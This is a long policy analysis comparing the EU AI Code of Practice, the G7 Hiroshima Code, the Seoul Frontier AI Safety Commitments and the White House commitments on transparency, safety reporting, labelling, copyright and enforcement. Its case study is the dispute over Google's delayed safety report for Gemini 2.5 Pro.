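A company that builds a product on somebody else's model needs to know how the model works and where it fails. The EU Code covers this information in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), which exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

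Signatories document each model by recording at least the items in a standard form. They keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who may receive each item. Some examples:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release date, general architecture, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
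| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Broad sources of training data, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main steps of training, and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in training data | Yes | Yes | No |
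| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office must request particular items from the completed form, stating its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Downstream firms, which build on a model, should receive the information intended for them without having to ask.

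The form is fairly brief. The European Commission recommends 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. The form has no entry for the results of safety tests, so a firm building on a model with systemic risk won't learn from it how the model performed in tests such as those for cyber offence.

More surprisingly, the final form still reserves the item on detecting bias for the authorities, despite CDT's complaint about the third draft. A company building recruitment software on a model can still use Measure 1.2 to request further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act. The provider must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, but can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

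The public has no right to see anything in the form. Oliver and Bommasani only encourage signatories to "consider" whether they can publish the documentation, in whole or in part.

The older texts offer less information to downstream firms. The G7 want transparency reports to be clear enough for "deployers and users" to interpret a system's output and use it properly, and mention instructions for use. The Seoul companies make no separate promise to their business customers, who must rely on public information.

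### Which government gets the information?

Under paragraph VII of the Seoul Commitments, companies that can't publish some details should still share them, "as appropriate", with trusted actors, including their home government or a body it appoints. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for most signatories and France for Mistral AI. The British government helped launch the commitments but is not the home government of any of the twenty companies.

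A signatory to the EU Code must send the AI Office a Model Report if it places the model on the EU market, whether its headquarters are in California or Paris. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to treat the report as confidential.

The Hiroshima Code's "relevant public authorities" could belong to any country. This helps a government that has neither a leading developer nor the EU's market power, because it can claim to be a relevant authority, though the developer still decides whether to share information with it.

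An American company that signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code could therefore give the EU's AI Office more information than it gives the US government. It must send the AI Office a full report on each model in the systemic-risk class, but it gives the US government whatever it considers appropriate. On some military matters, the US government could receive more. For example, if US law classified the results of a model test related to nuclear weapons, the company could share them with the US government but would have to redact them from its report to the AI Office. None of the three texts requires governments to share what they receive with one another.

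### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", without publishing a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set this against promises Google had made at the White House in 2023, under the Hiroshima Code and in Seoul. What the company disclosed, and when, became the subject of a dispute that lasted until the end of August:

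- *2 April.* A spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- *3 April.* Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". Google had by then made the model available to all its free users, according to TIME.
- *16 April.* Google published a model card (a short document on a model's design and testing) 22 days after the release. It didn't mention outside testers, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.
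- *28 April.* An updated version of 17 pages gave the results of specific evaluations. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.
- *Late June.* Google published a longer report, as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, records.

#### The complaint

On 29 August about 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of a "troubling breach of trust" and mainly cites paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google had declined to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had examined this model.

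The signatories also rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to state which government agencies and other outside parties tested each release, and when.

#### Google's reply

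Google DeepMind denied any breach. Its spokesperson said the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK institute and other third parties. The company also told TIME that the outsiders given the model included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK institute, though the institute received it only after the release.

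#### Who was right?

The complaint is strongest on paragraph VIII. The secrecy exceptions in paragraph VII cover only paragraphs I to VI, so Google couldn't use them to avoid explaining the role of governments. Google took about five months to say that the UK institute had received the model, although reporters had asked in April.

But paragraph VIII has no deadline and doesn't clearly call for an explanation for each model, so Google could argue that a general account of how it uses outside testers was enough. Companies promise to explain "how" outsiders take part, which doesn't necessarily mean naming them. This wording is too loose to support PauseAI's claim that the violation was "explicit". Still, the delay was hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency to outsiders, including governments.

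PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I, which seems fair. Companies promise to assess a model before they deploy it, and Google said it had done so. They should consider outside results only as appropriate. Giving the UK institute late access therefore broke no clear promise, but it meant the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

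Some of the disappointment came from expecting more than the companies had promised. TIME reported that signatories had pledged to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments, but in the commitments those words apply to capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, had said in a May 2024 government press release that the commitments would ensure transparency and accountability on companies' "plans to develop safe AI", but a company can publish its plans and still disclose little about a particular model.

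Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code fits the complaint better, because it calls for a report on every significant release and lists evaluation results among its examples. Nolan and Kahn write that Google had committed to comply with the Code, although the Code has no signature page. Google could still have replied that the G7 set no deadline and that it had eventually published its report.

Companies can also avoid publishing a report by arguing that a model falls outside the definition of a frontier model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan. Other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks, so the argument is reasonable under the Seoul definition. It would be weaker under the Hiroshima Code, since a release can be significant without being the best available.

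#### What the EU Code would have changed

The EU Code didn't exist when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. If it had applied, the AI Office would have been entitled to a full Model Report on the day of release, or by 15 April with the maximum delay. The report would have included the test results, an explanation of Google's choice of external evaluators and any available reports from those evaluators. The "experimental" label probably wouldn't have helped Google, because under the AI Act a company can place a model on the market without charging for it.

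The parliamentarians would have gained much less, because Google would have owed the public at most a summary, with no deadline. The British government would have had no right to the Model Report, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU.

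## What did each document add or leave out?

One promise at issue in the Gemini dispute, to report publicly on a model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", comes from eight voluntary commitments that American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, before the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments. Much of the wording that the Hiroshima and Seoul texts share also comes from those commitments, and some of it later entered EU law.

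### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) explains each commitment in a few sentences. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of the time. The Biden administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Kent Walker of Google expected the commitments to support the G7's efforts, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The G7 published the Hiroshima Code three months after the commitments.

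| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |
| Benefits of AI | "help address society's greatest challenges" | "address the world's greatest challenges" | "help address the world's greatest challenges" |
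| Security | "proprietary and unreleased model weights" | "proprietary and unreleased model weights" | "proprietary and unreleased model weights" |
| AI-generated content | "understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | "identify AI-generated content" | "understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" |
| Sharing | "information sharing among companies and governments" | "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" | "information sharing" |

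The best practices in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text follow the eight White House headings in the same order and mostly in the same words. The phrase "the world's greatest challenges" is an exception that matches the G7's wording. Neither the G7 nor the Seoul companies credited the White House, so we can only infer from the wording that they borrowed from it, but too many phrases match for this to be a coincidence.

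The Seoul companies adopted the White House headings but left out nearly all the detail beneath them, which is partly why their text is vague. Their promise to "work toward information sharing" is the first half of a White House heading. They dropped the second half, which specified who shares (companies and governments) and what they share (safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards). They also cut the ends of two headings about societal harm, removing "effects on fairness and bias" from the one on public reporting, and discrimination and privacy from the one on research. The words "bias", "discrimination" and "privacy" don't appear in the Seoul text.

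The G7 kept far more of the detail, sometimes including wording that didn't fit. The Hiroshima Code oddly uses "commit" and "organizations making these commitments", probably because the G7 copied this language from the White House text, in which companies had actually made promises.

The Hiroshima Code added incident reporting to the White House commitments' heading on information sharing. The Seoul Commitments went back to the White House version, which is probably why they don't mention incidents. The White House commitments also let companies leave evaluations of dangerous capabilities out of their public reports if publishing them would be irresponsible. The Hiroshima Code dropped this exception, so a developer that wants to withhold such results has to rely on the code's general references to risk.

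### From the G7 to the AI Act

Article 56 and Recital 116 of the AI Act both instruct the AI Office to encourage the drawing up of codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches".

Recital 110 of the Act also lists risks that "international approaches" had identified. It doesn't name the Hiroshima Code, but much of the list closely follows the Code's Action 1, and the item on chain reactions is identical. The White House had written of barriers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 left out a comma and wrote "design acquisition", and Recital 110 repeats the mistake.

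EU legislators left out the G7's remark that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence. They added problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" to the G7's list. Loss of control later became one of the four risks that the EU Code requires providers to assess.

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says the Hiroshima Code inspired the AI Act itself. That fits the risk list well but can't be true of the whole Act, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima process began.

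The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* acknowledges the instruction to take international approaches into account. It describes them as one influence alongside research, industry practice and the experience of providers. The EU Code nevertheless leaves out several subjects that the G7 and the Seoul companies had included.

### Labelling of AI-generated content

In Action 7, the G7 ask organisations to develop reliable ways for users to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, "where technically feasible". The accompanying data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Organisations should also try to build tools that let people check whether an item came from their system. The G7 also encourage labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

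The Seoul Commitments reduce the Hiroshima Code's provisions on labelling AI-generated content to one clause, which covers only "audio or visual content". The EU Code has no commitment on labelling because the EU moved the subject to a different part of the law.

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide AI systems and to "deployers", the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the text as amended in July 2026:

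- Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

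These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave some providers more time to comply. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the requirement for technical marks. Fines can reach EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

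A separate voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content helps companies comply, as the EU Code does for general-purpose models. The European Commission announced the final version in June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories combine digitally signed metadata with watermarks that people can't perceive, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The metadata can carry more information than the watermark, but someone can strip it from a file, so the watermark serves as a second layer.

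According to the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign the marking code must show compliance by other means, which market surveillance authorities will assess. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* clarify the scope of the duties. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can impose common rules.

Suppose a newspaper uses a chatbot to write an article about an election and a video generator to make a fake clip of a candidate giving a speech. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developers of both tools should make their output identifiable as AI-generated where feasible. The equivalent Seoul commitment covers only the clip. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, both developers must mark the output, and the newspaper must tell readers that the clip is artificial. The newspaper doesn't have to tell them that the article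 is AI-generated if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it.

EU law requires more on labelling than the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul Commitments do. It also binds newspapers, which neither document addresses as publishers. The EU Code itself does not cover labelling, so somebody who read only the Code would wrongly conclude that the EU no longer addresses it.

### Copyright and personal data

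The White House commitments did not mention copyright. The Hiroshima Code added it in Action 11, which encourages "appropriate safeguards" to respect privacy and intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content". It suggests measures such as testing and fine-tuning models so that they don't reveal confidential data. It also says organisations should comply with applicable law, which they already had to do. The Seoul Commitments mention neither copyright nor personal data.

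The EU Code turns the G7's single sentence on copyright into a chapter, because Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining", which includes collecting training data, unless the owner has reserved that right. The chapter has five measures:

1. The signatory draws up a copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date and assigns responsibility for it.
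2. When it crawls the web, it takes only content it can lawfully access. It doesn't get around paywalls, and it excludes sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers.
3. Its crawlers identify and respect owners' reservations of rights, including those in robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone.
4. It uses proportionate technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces its training material, and forbids infringing uses in its terms.
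5. It names a contact for rightsholders and deals with their complaints.

The crawling measures apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. They don't clearly apply if the signatory buys a finished dataset from a company that ignored robots.txt, although the signatory's copyright policy should still deal with the problem.

Soder and Prović note that the copyright chapter, unlike the transparency chapter, has no exemption for open-source models. They also note that a company that follows it can show compliance with the AI Act's copyright provisions but not automatically with copyright law itself, which is for the courts to decide. A newspaper could therefore still sue a signatory that had followed all five measures.

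Unlike the Hiroshima Code, which covers personal data in Action 11, the EU Code has no chapter on the subject, and its safety chapter mentions privacy only as an example of a risk to consider. The EU Code leaves personal data mainly to the GDPR, which is far stricter than Action 11, though how the GDPR applies to AI models is partly unsettled.

### Research, standards and global challenges

In Action 8 of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 ask organisations to prioritise research on a long list of subjects, including democratic values, child protection, disinformation and the climate. The Seoul Commitments retain a promise to prioritise research on "societal risks". The investment the companies promise in paragraph V is closer to improving their own procedures than to advancing the science for everyone.

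The EU Code contains no general commitment to do research. In the recitals of the safety chapter, signatories only recognise that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art. The duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations has some of the same effect as a research commitment, since a company whose tests fall behind must improve them. But that duty gives companies less reason to study a problem that isn't a systemic risk of their own models, such as the effect of chatbots on children's schoolwork.

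The Seoul companies made a firmer promise on technical standards than the G7 had asked for. The Hiroshima Code encourages organisations to contribute to international standards and, where appropriate, use them (Action 10), whereas the Seoul companies say they "will" contribute to emerging standards and take them into account (paragraph V).

The EU Code stands in for standards that don't yet exist. Soder and Prović explain that the European standards bodies normally supply the technical detail behind a law like the AI Act, but that this can take years. Under the Act, providers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request) is available. Standards remain important in Europe, but the main work on them takes place outside the Code.

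The last of the White House commitments was to use AI for "society's greatest challenges", with early cancer detection and climate change among the examples. Action 9 of the Hiroshima Code expanded this to include global health and education, linked it to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and called for organisations to support digital literacy. The Seoul Commitments have one clause on the subject, and the EU Code has none.

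This omission matters little. A company could claim to have kept the Seoul promise by selling a chatbot to a hospital, and it is hard to say what would break the promise. It is also unrelated to model safety, and a company could even cite it to justify releasing a model sooner.

### The additions

The table lists the main things each document added to the earlier texts, with the heading under which each is explained.

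| Document | Addition | Explained under |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Threats to democratic values; chain reactions | Which risks must a developer look for? |
| Hiroshima Code | Published policies on governance and risk management | What must a written safety framework contain? |
| Hiroshima Code | Reporting of incidents | Who must be told when something goes wrong? |
| Hiroshima Code | Safeguards for copyright and personal data | Copyright and personal data |
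| Seoul Commitments | Thresholds and a stopping rule | When must a developer stop? |
| Seoul Commitments | A safety framework with a publication deadline | What must a written safety framework contain? |
| Seoul Commitments | An explanation of how outsiders take part | What must be published, and what goes only to governments? |
| EU Code | Four compulsory risks and a procedure for finding others | Which risks must a developer look for? |
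| EU Code | Forecasts, separate risk roles, examples on whistleblowers | What must a written safety framework contain? |
| EU Code | A definition of independent evaluators; access for researchers | Who has to test a model, and when? |
| EU Code | A Security Goal that specifies the attackers | How well must model weights be protected? |
| EU Code | Deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Who must be told when something goes wrong? |
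| EU Code | The Model Report | What must be published, and what goes only to governments? |
| EU Code | Five copyright measures | Copyright and personal data |

### Why the drafters chose differently

The Hiroshima Code has the broadest agenda of the three. Its preamble includes helping to "seize the benefits" of AI as well as addressing its risks, and the G7 built it on the OECD's AI Principles, which are about AI in general. The G7 could easily add subjects because no organisation had to agree to the result.

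The companies had to agree to the Seoul commitments, and the summit was mainly about severe risks. The UK government presented shared thresholds for these risks as a central result. Copyright and digital literacy have no obvious place in a text focused on severe risks.

The range of signatories may also have affected the wording. The UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined, and a Chinese company might have found it awkward to promise to protect "democratic values", a phrase the G7 uses repeatedly. This is a guess, since the government did not link the wording to the signatories. It also doesn't explain the missing references to bias and privacy, which a company from any of these countries could have accepted.

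The reason a topic was included or left out is clearest for the EU Code. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office aims to ensure that codes cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Those duties include copyright, but labelling falls under Article 50, and no article requires companies to address climate change.

The words "at least" would have allowed the drafters to go further. But companies sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and a measure that the law did not require would have given them a reason not to sign.

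### Do the texts differ only in "how"?

Soder and Prović see an "almost remarkable consensus" between the EU Code and earlier texts that developers should manage risks, evaluate models, secure them and accept outside scrutiny. They argue that the EU Code differs in its level of detail, its link to enforceable law and the open process that produced it. They say it differs in substance only on copyright, where its measures reflect existing EU law. Prović works at the European Commission's AI Office, but the paper does not represent the Commission's position.

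The EU Code's omission of labelling and personal data doesn't count heavily against this view, because EU law as a whole covers them more strictly than the G7 asked. Its omission of global challenges doesn't either, since Soder and Prović are writing about how to govern powerful models, which is a different aim from solving problems such as cancer. The omission of safety research is a stronger objection, because the G7 and the Seoul companies both treated such research as part of developing AI responsibly.

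The view is harder to defend on risk management, where the documents disagree about what developers should do. The Hiroshima Code sets no thresholds, the Seoul Commitments do not require developers to report incidents, and the EU Code dropped discrimination from its compulsory list of risks during drafting.

The documents differ so much in how companies should share information with governments that they also differ in what companies commit to. After a theft of model weights, a signatory of the EU Code has five days to tell the AI Office, while a company that signed the Seoul Commitments could keep them without telling any government. Soder and Prović nevertheless count "sharing relevant information with governments" among the points of agreement.

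The consensus is also less remarkable because the G7 and the Seoul companies both reused large parts of the White House commitments, and the EU's legislators then copied much of the G7's list of risks. Matching phrases are therefore weak evidence that the drafters reached the same conclusions independently. Their changes to the borrowed wording are better evidence of what they wanted. The Seoul companies, for example, cut the words about bias and privacy.

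## How is compliance checked, and what have companies done?

Much of the practical difference between the three documents is in who checks whether companies do what they agreed to. For the Hiroshima Code, the OECD collects and publishes companies' own descriptions of their practices. No official body monitors the Seoul Commitments, so independent groups keep track as best they can. An EU regulator can demand documents, test models and impose fines, although the fines are for breaching the AI Act, not the EU Code.

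### The OECD's questionnaire

The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025, after the G7 asked it to find ways of monitoring the Hiroshima Code. Organisations answer questions about how they carry out the Code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers online in full. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics ranging from risk assessment, security and incident management to the labelling of AI-generated content and the use of AI for global challenges. Answers had no page limit and could cover a single model, the whole company or a mixture of the two.

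Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't assess whether the answers are true. The organisation attests to that itself, "to the best of their knowledge".

The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its own report. The OECD doesn't verify the reports, so it would normally have to learn of such a case from a journalist, a researcher or an employee. It can also remove an organisation that hasn't reported for more than a year. But when it launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026, the OECD (2026) only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

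#### Who has answered?

The first round produced 25 reports, the last of them in December 2025. The OECD's list shows another 35 published between 2 October and the end of November 2026. Sixteen of these came from organisations that had also taken part in the first round, and nineteen from newcomers. (The list leaves one American name blank in each round. The first must be Google, which the OECD (2025) named among the participants, and the second probably is too.)

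Many of the newcomers are small firms that use AI rather than develop the most advanced models. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no reports in the first round. RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, is among the reporting organisations, and a Korean preparatory school has now reported twice.

Nine organisations from the first round had not reported again by the end of November. One was Amazon, whose only report was by then thirteen months old. Yet Amazon was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to complete the new questionnaire. Mistral AI had made the same pledge but had not yet filed any report.

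Bogen and colleagues found that the eligibility rules for the first round excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both made the Seoul Commitments, are based there and so could not have taken part.

#### What did the answers contain?

The OECD's own analysis of 20 of the first reports, summarised in its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, is mostly favourable. Many organisations said they used red-teaming, and those developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The Hiroshima Code doesn't ask for thresholds, so this practice must have come from elsewhere, such as the Seoul Commitments or the companies' earlier policies. Tools for tracing AI-generated content were much less common and mostly limited to pilots at larger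 firms.

Several participants said the exercise was useful internally because it made their technical, legal and executive staff talk to each other. That benefit doesn't help outsiders judge whether a company's safeguards work.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Readers might therefore struggle to compare two companies, because one report could describe a product and the other company-wide governance.

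The wording of the questions made this worse, because many asked "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining how it does X or how well. Most organisations didn't clearly separate current practices from plans. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes had achieved anything.

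The developers of the largest models were not always the most forthcoming. Some wrote short answers that pointed to their own policies and model reports, and about a third of all submissions relied heavily on links. Companies can later change or delete the linked pages, which may make it impossible to tell what they claimed at the time.

Version 2.0 deals with some of these complaints. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. These changes should make the reports more relevant and easier to compare, but the OECD still does not verify what companies report. Participants also strongly oppose ranking the reports because they say it would penalise honesty. Their objection is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. But without ranking or verification,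 a careless company can get almost as much credit as a careful one if it writes a good report.

### Who keeps track of the Seoul promises?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, because anyone can see whether a company has put one online. METR keeps an index of these documents. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of the twenty companies as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR listed two more as partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

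That leaves twelve companies with the kind of framework they had promised. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. There appears to be no official count of how many companies met it, but at most ten of the original sixteen can have done so, because six still had no full framework ten months after the summit. The other four companies joined only in the month of the summit.

The table combines METR's index with the OECD's list. It treats the unnamed American company in the OECD's second round as Google.

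| Seoul companies | Safety framework, December 2025 | OECD reports, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Published | Both rounds |
| Amazon | Published | First round only |
| Cohere | Published | Second round only |
| G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | Published | None |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | None |
| Samsung Electronics | For on-device AI | None |
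| Mistral AI | None | None, but pledged |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | None |

Mistral AI signed the whole EU Code, so if it has a model in the systemic-risk class, it must give the AI Office a safety framework, and it may well have written one. The EU Code lets companies keep the full framework confidential. Mistral could therefore be complying with the stricter EU Code while breaking its Seoul commitment to publish a framework.

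METR doesn't grade the frameworks and warns readers not to treat inclusion in its index as an endorsement. Anyone who did grade them could judge only the text. Until a model crosses a company's threshold, outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the company would hold it back, as paragraph IV requires. They can see when a company rewrites its promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but only because the company publishes the new version.

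### How close were companies to the EU Code before it applied?

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares each measure in the safety commitments of the EU Code's third draft with companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards. The documents came from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies.

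This is evidence against the claim that the drafters invented their demands in Brussels. A company that calls a measure unworkable has to explain why several of its competitors had already described something similar.

Although most measures had precedents at five companies, no single company necessarily had precedents for most of them, because the five can differ from measure to measure. A relevant passage may also be less demanding than the measure itself. For instance, a promise to "work with external experts" would be a loose precedent for outside testing, but would not satisfy the EU definition of an independent evaluator. And a policy describes only what a company intends to do. Stelling and colleagues did not present their comparison as a test of legal compliance.

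The draft also lost some detail before the Code became final, including the separate commitment on whistleblowers, so the count of measures with precedents may not hold for the final text.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) uses the final text but covers only incident reporting, comparing the Code's rules with what each company has disclosed about its own arrangements. For Anthropic, which had already signed the Code, it found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic may have had an unpublished internal procedure, since the Code doesn't require it to publish one. The finding still suggests that companies' public documents covered incidents less fully than the broad result of Stelling and colleagues would imply.

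### What can the AI Office do?

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the ordinary course of a case, it would use them in this order:

1. It may begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the provider (the European Commission's *Article 91*).
2. It requests documents and information. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines.
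3. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
4. It can demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can also impose a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 50 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 1.5 billion. A start-up with a turnover of EUR 40 million could in theory face a fine of EUR 15 million, more than a third of its turnover.

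The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help build its capacity to test models, and the Commission is setting up its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before release. That would allow outside scrutiny during the long period when no outsider has a guaranteed role, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model still in the laboratory.

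#### The fines belong to the Act

The AI Office can't fine anyone for breaking the EU Code. If a signatory reports the theft of its model weights after twelve days instead of five, it has missed the Code's deadline. But the Commission could fine the company only if it found that the company had intentionally or negligently broken Article 55 of the Act, which requires a report "without undue delay". The Commission could cite the Code's five-day deadline as evidence of what counts as undue delay. A company that never signed the Code and also reported after twelve days would be subject to the same article and the same maximum fine.

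Following every measure in the Code doesn't rule out a fine either. When its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission listed the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four compulsory risks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The chairs of the Code's working groups had hoped for narrower enforcement, but a provider that has ruled out every fundamental-rights risk probably can't count on that.

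#### Older models

Article 111 of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. The extension matters less each month because the leading companies replace their models quickly, and every newer model already has to comply. It matters more for companies that still sell products built on old models.

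#### What does signing change?

Signing the EU code gives a company an agreed way to show compliance and should mean fewer questions from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office knows less about how companies that haven't signed work and will typically need more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model over its lifetime.

The Commission also said that if signatories didn't carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and work with them. It gave the example of the security measures in Commitment 6, which can take a long time to put in place. The Commission's reason for this leniency was that the Code was new, so a company that still hasn't secured its data centres in 2027 will have a weaker claim to it.

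When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice, so a signatory might pay less than another company for the same breach. But signing gives no immunity, and the AI Office has already sent formal questions to two of the best-known signatories.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

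The first of two sets of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The second set covered copyright and training data, and she said it had about twenty recipients. Mondaq gives more than thirty for the second set, but that may be the total for both.

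According to Mondaq, the companies that received the copyright questions had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. So far, the office seems to have used its formal powers on copyright mainly against companies that had not co-operated.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to the full 3% or EUR 15 million for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly. For some AI systems, however, a company may decline to answer a simple request.

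The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). None of the Chinese companies that made the Seoul Commitments has signed the EU Code, so some of the requests probably went to non-signatories. This fits the system's design, because the duty to answer comes from the Act.

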